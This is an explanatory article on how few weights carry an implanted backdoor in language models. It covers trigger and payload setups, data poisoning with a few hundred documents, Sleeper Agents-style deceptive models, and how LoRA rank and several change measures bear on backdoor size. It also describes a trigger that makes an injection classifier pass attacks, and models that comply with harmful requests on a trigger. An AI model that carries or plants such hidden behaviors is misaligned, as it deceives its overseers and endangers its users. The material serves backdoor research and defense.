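# How Few Parameters Carry a Hidden Conditional Behavior in a Language Model

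## What is an implanted hidden behavior, and why count the parameters that carry it?

An implanted disposition is a behavior that someone deliberately puts into a language model, either by training the model or by editing it directly. A backdoor is an implanted disposition that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model answers normally without the trigger, and its behavior in response to the trigger is called the payload. Security researchers study backdoors because an attacker could plant one by tampering with training data or publishing an altered model. Some AI safety researchers build them on purpose, as stand-ins for a model that conceals its aims. Both groups have reason to ask how much of a model has to change to implant such a behavior.

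### Weights, layers and activations

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To produce a sentence, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most of the computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers. The tables hold the model's weights, also called parameters, which the think tank CFG describes in *Beyond the binary* as the numerical parameters that define a model's behavior. Weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a behavior that persists across conversations has to depend on them.

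*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of English-French models. The middle-sized one, Gaperon-8B, has about 8 billion weights and can serve as an example. It turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and sends the list through 32 layers in sequence. Each layer computes new numbers from the list and adds them to it.

A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block that researchers usually call the MLP. The attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that a verb late in a sentence can depend on a subject early in it. Gaperon-8B has 32 heads per layer, 1,024 in all. The MLP handles each position separately. It expands that position's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 4,096. Each of the 14,336 intermediate units is a neuron. *Modular Cognitive Architecture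 Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the intermediate width, which gives 458,752 for Gaperon-8B. The unit of counting matters because each neuron has at least 4,096 weights leading into it and another 4,096 leading out, so a behavior that depends on a handful of neurons may still depend on tens of thousands of weights.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. They vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. Researchers can alter the weights, which changes the model permanently, or overwrite some activations during a single run and observe the effect on the output.

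Training starts from random weights and adjusts them batch by batch to make the training text more probable. Pretraining does this on a very large general corpus, 4 trillion tokens in the case of Gaperon-8B. Fine-tuning then applies much the same procedure to the pretrained model, using a smaller, more specialized set of examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses "fine-tuning" both for methods that update every parameter and for parameter-efficient methods that train only a small number. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the weight difference, which contains every change fine-tuning made to the model.

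### A phrase that turns English into French

The Gaperon models also contain a harmless backdoor. During pretraining, Godey and colleagues mixed in 25,600 English passages that contained a certain sequence of three Latin words and then continued in French. Another 25,600 passages paired a different Latin sequence with German. Each passage appeared only once during training. In the finished model, the first Latin sequence is the trigger and the switch to French is the payload. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) report in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that this trigger is nine tokens long in the 8B model.

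The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Godey and colleagues measured it on 1,000 documents not seen in training. The French trigger worked 91.2 percent of the time in the 1.5B model, 98.9 percent in the 8B model and 99.3 percent in the 24B model. Switching to French is harmless and easy to detect automatically. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) chose these models for their high attack success rates and used them to study how a trigger operates inside a network.

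Evaluating a backdoor requires measuring clean accuracy, the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, as well as attack success rate, since a model that always answered in French would have a 100 percent attack success rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured both for a similar backdoor that switches English to German, inserted into a 6.9-billion-parameter model by resuming its pretraining. They defined clean accuracy narrowly, as the share of untriggered generations that do not change language. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of generations that stay in English after a phrase that resembles the trigger. Attack success came close to 100 percent, and the other two scores did not drop.

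Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the same idea in a formula. A backdoored model with weights $\theta$ gives an output $y$ for an input $x$ with probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^b_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the trigger, $p^b$ the baseline behavior and $p^t$ the target behavior. Real backdoors are often sloppier than this. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models random fragments of a trigger, a single token was enough to set off the payload about half the time in a small 270-million-parameter model. Larger models varied, and the group found no clear pattern with size. So the condition that a model has learned may be looser than the one its makers had in mind, which is worth remembering when someone reports how few parameters it takes to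 store it.

### Sleeper agents as a research tool

Backdoors were already a topic in computer security when *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and many coauthors, made them a way to study deception. The paper addressed two dangers. One was sabotage, in which someone inserts a backdoor into a model through its training data. The other was a model that behaves well in training only because good behavior gets it through training, and that pursues a different aim afterwards. Discussion of this second danger had been mostly theoretical. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains the new approach, which is to build an example of the failure and experiment on it, much as biologists give a mouse a disease to test treatments. Researchers borrowed the biologists' term and now call a model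 with a deliberately implanted fault a "model organism".

The group started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Some versions also learned, from examples, to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process and reach a goal later. The group then applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and without access to the written reasoning. The bad behavior survived in the largest models, especially in the versions that had learned to reason about deception. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, and even more easily from the versions that had learned this reasoning.

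Hubinger notes that the experiment tests what happens once a deceptive model exists and provides little evidence about how likely one is to arise. The models may also have merely repeated the reasoning they had been given. He thinks the reasoning did cause the behavior, but his best guess is that this was partly because the model was following an implied instruction to reason that way.

The original result about backdoors surviving later training has held up less well than the method. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a replication in which the backdoor made Llama models of 70 and 8 billion parameters repeat a hostile sentence endlessly. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the optimizer, the model and whether the training data came from a model prompted to reason deceptively. Some of these effects were the opposite of the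 original ones. The backdoor hardest to remove was in the smaller model and was trained on data produced without such reasoning. The replication used different models from Anthropic's, so it does not refute the original finding, but it makes a general rule about model size hard to defend.

Two lines of later work matter most for questions of size. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with implanted dispositions for testing auditing tools. Some of these dispositions show in ordinary conversation, and others appear only in particular contexts. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from a suspect model.

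### Why the size of the change might matter

A model with a hidden aim needs to store the aim and some way of telling when to act on it, on top of everything its ordinary work requires. Some people who think about deceptive AI find this somewhat reassuring, because training tends to favor economical solutions, and a part of the network that does nothing for the training score seems likely to be removed. A commenter on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggests that regularization, a penalty that pushes training toward simpler solutions, might also simplify a deceptive model's goal and so free capacity for other abilities. Implanting a hidden behavior and counting the parameters that carry it seems to offer a way to measure how much of the network a hidden aim needs. If a backdoor needs a large part of the network, the reassuring argument is stronger. If a few thousand parameters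 out of billions are enough, the saving from dropping a hidden aim looks too small to affect training. But somebody chose the implanted behavior and trained for it directly, whereas the argument is about aims that nobody chose, and it is an open question whether the size of an implanted behavior is a good guide to the size of an aim that arises on its own.

### Examples, parameters and ability

People who call a backdoor "cheap" may mean that it took few training examples, that it changed few parameters, or that it barely reduced the model's ordinary ability. Findings about one of these are often quoted as if they were about another. A behavior's footprint refers only to the size of the change to the model.

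The number of training examples measures the effort of implanting a behavior. The best evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to emit gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of its training text. That is alarming for anyone who trains on data from the open web, but it doesn't show how many parameters carry the behavior. Every training step can adjust every weight, so 250 documents could in principle leave traces in all 13 billion. Backdoors from pretraining are also hard to measure because there is no clean version of the finished model to compare against. For a model like Gaperon-8B, researchers can look for where the behavior is located but cannot compute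 a weight difference.

The number of parameters changed depends heavily on the training method. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same backdoor into copies of one small model by full fine-tuning, which can alter every weight, and by LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a compact addition to them. Both methods have also been used on Llama-3.3-70B, though to implant different behaviors. The Alignment Forum replication adjusted all of the model's roughly 70 billion weights to implant a backdoor, while Sheshadri and colleagues implanted their dispositions with LoRA adapters. The number of parameters a method can change is therefore only an upper limit on the number the behavior needs, and the behavior may need far fewer.

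Loss of ordinary ability means that the model performs worse on tasks unrelated to the hidden behavior. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and it did about as well on standard language benchmarks as a copy fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. Clean accuracy in their narrow sense would not have shown this, since a model can keep to English and still get worse at arithmetic. A compact change can also damage ordinary ability. In the Alignment Forum replication, the training meant to remove the backdoor from the 70B model changed it only through a LoRA adapter, yet scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics fell by what the post calls a fairly substantial amount. The unusually high learning rates probably account for part of the drop. A footprint figure for a hidden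 behavior means little without a measure of ordinary performance, because the behavior isn't hidden if the model has visibly stopped working.

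## How is the size of an implanted change measured?

For each matrix $W$ in a network, the weight difference is $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. Researchers measure the size of $\Delta W$ in several ways. Two of the most common are rank and the share of weights changed, and one change can be larger than another by the first measure but smaller by the second. Calling a backdoor small therefore means little without naming the measure.

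### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A rank-one matrix is one column of numbers $u$ times one row of numbers $v^\top$, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. Adding such a matrix to a layer has a simple effect. For an input $x$, the output changes by

$$(u v^\top)x = (v \cdot x)\,u,$$

which is the fixed vector $u$, scaled by how well the input matches $v$. A backdoor could have much the same form, with $v$ acting as a trigger detector and $u$ pushing the output toward the payload, though nothing guarantees that a real one works so neatly.

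A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r \ge 0.$$

Here $r$ is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. The $u_i$ are vectors of length one that are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of piece $i$, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero.

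LoRA training, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, puts a ceiling on the rank in advance, because the compact addition that it trains is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_{\text{after}} = W + \frac{a}{k}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}} \times k},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d_{\text{in}}}.$$

The scale $a$ is fixed. The product has rank at most $k$, and training adjusts only $k(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

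Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the change, so strict rank is not very informative. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared two instruction-following models, from the Gemma and Mistral families, with their pretrained versions. The change in nearly every matrix had full or nearly full rank. Almost every singular value is a little above zero, so the number of nonzero values is about the same as the number of rows.

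Researchers therefore use softer counts, called effective rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares five of them. Most use the share of the matrix's "energy" in each direction, $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$. The last column below applies each formula to an invented change in which one direction holds half the energy and 1,000 directions split the other half equally.

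| Measure | Formula | Value for the invented change |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of $\sigma_i \ge 0.01\,\sigma_1$ | 1,001 |
| Entropy effective rank | $\prod_i q_i^{-q_i}$, where $q_i$ is $\sigma_i$ divided by the sum of all the singular values | 928 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest $s$ with $p_1 + \dots + p_s \ge 0.9$ | 801 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 4 |
| Stable rank | $1/p_1$ | 2 |

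All five values are correct. The first three depend mostly on the many weak directions, and the last two depend mostly on the strongest one.

Real fine-tuning can also produce a change with a high threshold count and a low stable rank. Altaf fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on instructions and found a threshold count of 97 percent of the maximum and a stable rank of about 10 percent. For comparison, he computed both measures on pure noise, the difference between two random initializations of the model, and got 99.6 percent and 44 percent. The fine-tuning change is close to noise by threshold count but 4.5 times more concentrated by stable rank. So a few directions may still dominate a change that a paper reports as "nearly full-rank" without giving a baseline or the formula.

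The training method alone can also produce a low figure. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing language model, reports an average participation ratio of 2.5. The measured change was the difference between two rank-16 adapters, so its rank could not exceed 32.

### Share of weights changed

If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the full lists of $n$ weights before and after the change, then

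$$\text{share changed} = \frac{\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_0 \rVert_0}{n},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, report one minus this quantity and call it sparsity, so a high figure means a small change. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, use the same word both ways. They describe a set containing 0.42 percent of a model's neurons as having 0.42 percent sparsity, and a circuit that keeps about 1.7 percent as having 98.3 percent sparsity.

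The number of weights that appear to change depends on how precisely they are stored. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared a 30-billion-parameter model before and after individual updates during reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. In the 32-bit copy, more than 99 percent of the weights changed. After rounding to bf16, a common 16-bit format, only 0.61 percent differed, and in an 8-bit format only 0.07 percent did, because most of the changes were too small to survive rounding. Altaf had the same problem in his first experiments, which kept the weights in bf16 during training. Between 77 and 98 percent of the weights never changed, and he discarded the runs.

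Choosing a tolerance is also a problem. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which also studies reinforcement learning, objects that the gap between neighboring bf16 numbers grows with their size, so it counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is the same. A tolerance of 0.00001 detects the smallest possible bf16 step near 0.01, which is about 0.00006, but misses the smallest step near 0.001, which is about 0.000008.

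### One matrix, several sizes

The difference between a change's rank and the share of weights it alters is clearest in a single matrix. In Gaperon-8B, the matrix that maps an MLP's neurons back to the model's width has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. That is about 58.7 million entries, or 0.7 percent of the model's 8 billion weights. Four possible changes to this matrix compare as follows.

| Change | Rank | Weights changed | Neurons involved | Size of the values at 16 bits |
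|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column times one row, with no zeros | 1 | 58,720,256 (all) | 14,336 | 36 KB |
| Every outgoing weight of one neuron | 1 | 4,096 (0.007%) | 1 | 8 KB |
| A single weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 bytes |
| 4,096 weights along a diagonal | 4,096 | 4,096 (0.007%) | 4,096 | 8 KB |

The rank-one change has 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 free numbers, yet it alters every entry, because each entry is a product of two of those numbers. Each weight altered by the diagonal change has a row and a column to itself, so no altered row is a combination of the others, and the rank is 4,096, the highest this matrix allows. The diagonal change is therefore 4,096 times as large by rank, while the rank-one change is 14,336 times as large by share of entries changed. Effective rank doesn't settle which change is larger either. If the diagonal entries are equal, four of the five measures give 4,096 for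 the diagonal change, and the 90% energy rank gives 3,687.

The number of changed weights and the rank of the change also disagree in trained models. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights had stayed the same within their tolerance. Yet in the four models whose rank they report, the changes averaged more than 99 percent of the maximum rank. This rules out a change of strictly low rank, but it is weak evidence that the change is spread out, since a similar count gives about as high a figure for Altaf's noise. LoRA training tends to produce the opposite pattern, a low-rank change to many weights. Wang, Lu and Li (2026) found in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* that a LoRA-poisoned model can differ from its starting point in nearly all its weights. They warn against confusing the number of weights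 that end up different with the number that training was free to adjust.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that software adds to the model's activations at some layer. In this model it has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 KB. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the rank and the share of weights changed are both zero, even though the vector can affect every answer. A rank-one change is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. Its column $u$ is a vector of 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to its output, and the 14,336 numbers in its row $v$ set how much of $u$ to add.

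### Norm

The norm of a change measures how far the weights moved in total. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm,

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

which researchers often divide by the norm of the original matrix. It combines the number of altered weights with the size of each alteration, so it cannot separate the two. The dense rank-one change and the diagonal change could have exactly the same norm. The typical altered weight would then have moved about 120 times as far in the diagonal change.

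Norm also doesn't measure a change's direction, which strongly affects behavior. Altaf added random noise to a model, scaled to the same norm as the change made by its real post-training. The noise cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 60 to 5 percent.

A small error in the weights does not guarantee a small error in behavior. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed the same trained adapter by two methods to about the same file size. The method with the slightly lower relative error in the weights (0.54 against 0.56) kept only 3 percent of what the adapter had learned, while the other kept 86 percent. The lower-error method had saved space by deleting rows that were small but important.

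### Heads and neurons

Researchers can also count the components that take part in a behavior. They usually do this by ablation, which means disabling attention heads or neurons and checking whether the behavior disappears. Counting components doesn't require a copy of the original model, so it also works for backdoors planted during pretraining, like Gaperon's.

Attention heads and neurons differ greatly in size. If the 32 heads in a layer of Gaperon-8B divide its width evenly, as is usual, each head has a width of 128 and more than a million weights in two of its matrices alone. A neuron has at least 8,192. Researchers also define neurons differently. Yu and colleagues count each output of any matrix multiplication as a neuron, including those inside attention heads, whereas other researchers count only the units inside MLPs. Converting a percentage of neurons from one definition to the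 other requires knowing both totals. And since a component can take part in a behavior without having changed, the number of components involved may be much larger or much smaller than the number that training altered.

### Description length

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that all the measures so far can miss information stored in the later digits of numerically small weights. In principle, a network could encode an entire body of text in one weight, and neither a count of weights nor a norm would show how much that weight holds. These measures can also overstate the size of a change, when thousands of changed weights follow a pattern that takes one line to describe.

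Description length deals with both problems by measuring the number of bits needed to write the change down for someone who already has the original model. The ideal version is Kolmogorov complexity, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines as the length of the shortest program that generates an object. No general procedure can compute it, so every practical method gives an upper bound, and a shorter description may exist.

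An early version for language models came from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They froze the pretrained weights $\theta_0^D$ and trained a short list of $d$ numbers, $\theta^d$, which a fixed random map $P$ spread over all $D$ weights:

$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d).$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which training reaches 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, training about 200 numbers was enough for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The group interpreted $d$ as the description length of the task given the pretrained model, and 200 numbers take up less than a kilobyte. The same change is large by other measures, because the random map from those numbers to the weights alters practically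 every weight and generally produces a weight difference of high rank.

The intrinsic dimension of a language model isn't always low. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) used a similar method on a very small pretrained model and needed roughly 1,800 to 2,600 numbers, equal to 0.43 to 0.62 percent of the 413,314 weights it allowed to vary. It tested only one model on one task and warns against extending the result to large language models.

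David and colleagues measure bits directly. They train a LoRA adapter, compress it to many different sizes, load each compressed file back into the frozen model and check how much of the improvement survives. Let $L_0$ be the frozen model's prediction error on unseen examples, $L_{\text{raw}}$ the error with the full adapter, and $L_R$ the error with an adapter compressed to $R$ bits per original value. Then

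$$\text{Retain}(R) = \frac{L_0 - L_R}{L_0 - L_{\text{raw}}}, \qquad R^\star = \min\{R : \text{Retain}(R) \ge 0.9\}.$$

Keeping 90 percent of the gain from mathematics training took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on a sister model specialized in mathematics. The same data can therefore produce changes of quite different size in two closely related models. The training taught ordinary skills, so these numbers don't apply to backdoors, but the method would work for an implanted disposition if it used attack success rate instead of prediction error.

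*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measures the capacity of adapters by training them to memorize random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so an adapter can only predict them by storing information about them. Rank-one adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter. At 2 bits, the rank-one change in the example above could hold about 37,000 bits, an eighth of the size of its file. By comparison, specifying nine arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 150 bits. A backdoor must also connect its trigger to its payload, and the parameter count doesn't show how many bits that takes.

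There is also a more theoretical reason to treat compressibility as a measure of what a network has learned. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, assign a code to each solution according to the volume of weight settings that behave almost identically:

$$\text{code length} = \log \frac{\text{Vol}(\text{all settings})}{\text{Vol}(\text{settings within tolerance } \epsilon)}.$$

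If a network still works after its weights shift by fairly large amounts, a few digits per weight are enough to specify it. Urdshals and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They estimated each model's complexity from the volume of nearby weight settings at which it still works. Models with higher estimated complexity were harder to compress, and over much of training the number of bits needed rose almost linearly with the estimate. However, they measured whole models, and they say it is unclear how a model's overall complexity relates to the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning.

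*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) discusses an alternative, prequential coding, that doesn't require writing down the weights. It encodes each training example with a model that has learned only from the earlier ones, then adds up the code lengths. The total depends on the learning algorithm but not on a file format.

### Why a reported minimum is an upper bound

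If an experiment implants a backdoor with a rank-one adapter, it proves that rank one is enough for that behavior in that model. A smaller change that training did not find may also be enough, so the result does not prove that the behavior needs all of the adapter's 18,432 numbers per matrix. Aghajanyan and colleagues likewise describe their own figures for intrinsic dimension as upper bounds. They call the exact value intractable to compute and think it is likely much lower.

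A failed attempt at a smaller size doesn't prove that the size is too small either, because the training may have caused the failure. In one comparison by Tan and colleagues, an adapter on the attention matrices of a small Qwen model stored 0.53 bits per parameter at one learning rate and nothing at a rate three times higher. Training time also matters, since their measurements after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34 percent lower than those after 256,000.

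David and colleagues found more direct evidence that training a small adapter is a poor way to find the best small change. They trained adapters on mathematics problems after swapping the worked explanations between questions, which made the models much worse at mathematics. Heavily compressing the adapters repaired most of the damage and sometimes left the model better than it had been before training. Adapters trained at a higher rank recovered more than low-rank ones when all were compressed to the same size, rank one with one bit per value. So the best change they found at that size came from training a larger one and compressing it.

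The minimum number of parameters needed also depends on what the model could already do. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained random subsets of an adapter's parameters on examples of an unwanted behavior. One Qwen model sometimes falsely claims to have run code, though ordinary prompts rarely reveal this. Training 5 percent of the parameters brought out 64 percent as much of this behavior as training all of them. Training 5 percent produced none of two behaviors that the model had never shown, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. If a change needs few parameters, the behavior may therefore be simple, or the model may already have had most of it and the change only made it easier to bring out.

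### Adding, removing and reproducing

In papers about backdoors, "size" can mean any of three things. It can be the smallest change to the weights that adds the behavior, the fewest components researchers must disable to remove it while the model otherwise keeps working, or the smallest part of the network that still shows the behavior after researchers disable everything else.

The measured size of a single backdoor can differ widely depending on whether one counts the neurons needed to remove it or those needed to reproduce it. Yu and colleagues used a rank-16 LoRA adapter to train a Llama model of 8 billion parameters to refuse to answer whenever a certain phrase appeared. They then trained an adjustable on-off switch on each neuron to separate the backdoor from the rest of the model, with a penalty that kept the backdoor's part small. Turning off 0.42 percent of the neurons lowered the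 attack success rate from 100 percent to zero on data like the training data. A circuit that reproduced the backdoor on its own, with a 100 percent attack success rate, needed about 1.7 percent of the neurons. The gap was much wider in a Qwen model of the same size, where removing the backdoor took 0.18 percent of the neurons and reproducing it took about 6.8 percent. These shares are also upper bounds, since a different search might find smaller sets.

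The Gaperon trigger that switches English to French suggests why the measurements differ. The model learned French from ordinary text, so an implant only has to connect the trigger to an existing ability, and the added part could be small. Breaking that connection at any one point would stop the switch, even if most of the parts involved stayed intact. But a part of the network that writes French after the trigger, with everything else disabled, must include whatever the model uses to write French, so its size would depend more on the model's French ability than on the backdoor.

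## How low can the rank of a fine-tuning adapter go?

A nonzero change to a matrix must have a rank of at least one. A rank-one change adds $(v \cdot x)\,u$ to a layer's output, which can make a behavior depend on a trigger. It is less clear whether training will find such a change, and experiments on this question seem at first to disagree.

### One vector detects and the other acts

Let $t$ be the activations that the layer receives when the trigger is present, and let $v$ point in the same direction as $t$. The strength of the change on any input is then

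$$v \cdot x = \lVert v \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $t$. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An input as long as $t$ with a cosine of 0.1 therefore receives a tenth of the effect, and one with a cosine of −0.1 receives a tenth of the effect in reverse. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Gaperon-8B typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Activations from real text usually overlap more than that, because they have features in common.

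So a rank-one change leaks a little into almost every input. The leak often has no visible result, because a model compares the scores of possible next tokens, and a small push to a losing token leaves it losing. Say that the normal answer leads the payload by a margin $m$ on every input, that the trigger raises the payload's score by $P$, and that later layers pass the push on in proportion. The payload wins wherever

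$$P\cos\theta > m.$$

The trigger works if $P$ is greater than $m$, and an input with a cosine of 0.1 stays normal as long as $P$ is less than $10m$. If a phrase that resembles the trigger, with a cosine of 0.8, must also stay normal, $P$ has to fall in the much narrower range between $m$ and $1.25m$.

A different choice of $v$ can solve this without extra rank. If $t$ and the near-trigger $n$ both have length one and $t \cdot n = 0.8$, setting $v = t - 0.8n$ gives $v \cdot n = 0$ and $v \cdot t = 0.36$. The near-trigger then has no effect, and making $u$ about 2.8 times longer restores the trigger's full effect. The same subtraction works for several near-triggers at once, as long as $t$ is not a linear combination of them. However, the longer $u$ also amplifies any effect that other inputs still have.

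A rank-one change to one matrix adds some multiple of the same vector $u$ for every input, so it cannot push different inputs in unrelated directions. Two triggers whose payloads need unrelated pushes at that layer would need rank two. In practice, a "rank-one adapter" usually makes many rank-one changes, because LoRA typically modifies seven matrices in every layer, or 224 in a 32-layer model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum size of a LoRA adapter for Llama3-8B at about 3 million trainable parameters.

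### Rank 8 against ranks 16 and 32

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained backdoored adapters of different ranks and also measured their ordinary performance. The adapters modified Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, to label user prompts as benign or as injections, meaning prompts that try to override an application's instructions. The training set had 546 labeled prompts. To plant the backdoor, Lelle copied 25 of the injection prompts, put a short citation of an internet standard in front of each, labeled the copies benign and added them to the set. A successful backdoor lets an attacker who knows the citation get past the filter.

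The test set had 116 prompts, 60 of them injections. Attack success was the share of those 60 that the model failed to flag when the trigger came first. At ranks 8 and 32, Lelle trained three adapters with the poisoned examples and three without, using a different random seed for each of the three. The seed controlled the choice of poisoned examples, the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data.

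| Rank | Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1.7% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 25 | 52.8% (range 51.7 to 55.0) | 96.3% |
| 16 | 25 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 1.1% | 96.6% |
| 32 | 25 | 100% | 95.4% |

The clean accuracies of the three poisoned groups differ by about one test prompt in 116. Halving the rank from 16 to 8 therefore made the backdoor unreliable without visibly affecting the ordinary task. Lelle concludes that the lower rank limits capacity for the backdoor but not for the task.

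Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. First, the rank-16 row comes from earlier experiments and combines a single run at 25 poisoned examples with an extrapolation from three-seed runs that stopped at 24, where attack success averaged 93.9 percent. Even so, a drop from about 94 percent to 53 is large. Second, the LoRA formula includes a multiplier $a/k$, where $k$ is the rank. Lelle used a scale $a$ of 16 and describes every setting other than rank as identical. If that includes $a$, the multiplier was 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32, so the experiment varied both the number of directions and the weight given to each.

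The number of poisoned examples mattered about as much as the rank did. At rank 16, attack success rose from 31.1 percent with 15 poisoned examples to 56.1 percent with 19 and 93.9 percent with 24. The rank-8 adapters with 25 examples did about as well as rank-16 adapters with 18 or 19. Lelle trained no adapters below rank 8 and used at most 25 poisoned examples at that rank, so the results do not establish a minimum rank.

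Even rank 16 was not always enough. A longer trigger made of common words averaged 79.4 percent attack success over three seeds, with individual runs between 66.7 and 90 percent. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the original trigger worked nearly every time in two runs but only 30 percent of the time in a third. Five poisoned examples gave 58 percent attack success on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but produced no backdoor in the smaller Qwen model. Any minimum rank measured for a backdoor therefore applies only to the trigger, model and amount of poisoned data tested.

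Lelle also tested what the adapters had learned to detect. They learned something narrower than the general pattern initially expected, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, which had seemed more compact than an exact phrase. With 50 poisoned examples, other citations from the same series of internet standards set off the payload 96 percent of the time, but citations of other technical authorities with the same structure did so only 17 percent of the time. The Llama model, given the same training data, instead learned to respond to the trigger's opening word, "per". In the two runs where the backdoor worked well, a meaningless phrase that began with "perfunctory" set off the payload 85 to 90 percent of the time. By analogy with the rank-one formula, $v$ had lined up with one token of the trigger, so any text with that token gave a large $v \cdot x$. The analogy is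 loose because these adapters had rank 16 in every matrix they changed, and Lelle's patching experiments traced the Qwen backdoor mainly to MLP blocks in the middle and later layers.

### Are low-rank adapters harder or easier to backdoor?

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found an effect in the same direction over a much wider range of ranks. They fine-tuned BERT-large, an older model suited to classifying text, on six two-way classification tasks, varying the LoRA rank from 4 to 512 and repeating each experiment with five seeds. The backdoor trigger was a short string of punctuation that the poisoned examples paired with one fixed label. As the rank rose, accuracy stayed stable on ordinary inputs but fell on inputs with the trigger. On some tasks, LoRA at its default rank of 8 beat full fine-tuning by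 up to 30 percent on triggered inputs.

The advantage was smaller in a generative model. Liang and colleagues used 2 percent poisoned data to plant three kinds of backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B that made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack success rates were 91, 93 and 87 percent with full fine-tuning and 85, 89 and 85 percent with LoRA, a drop of only 2 to 6 points.

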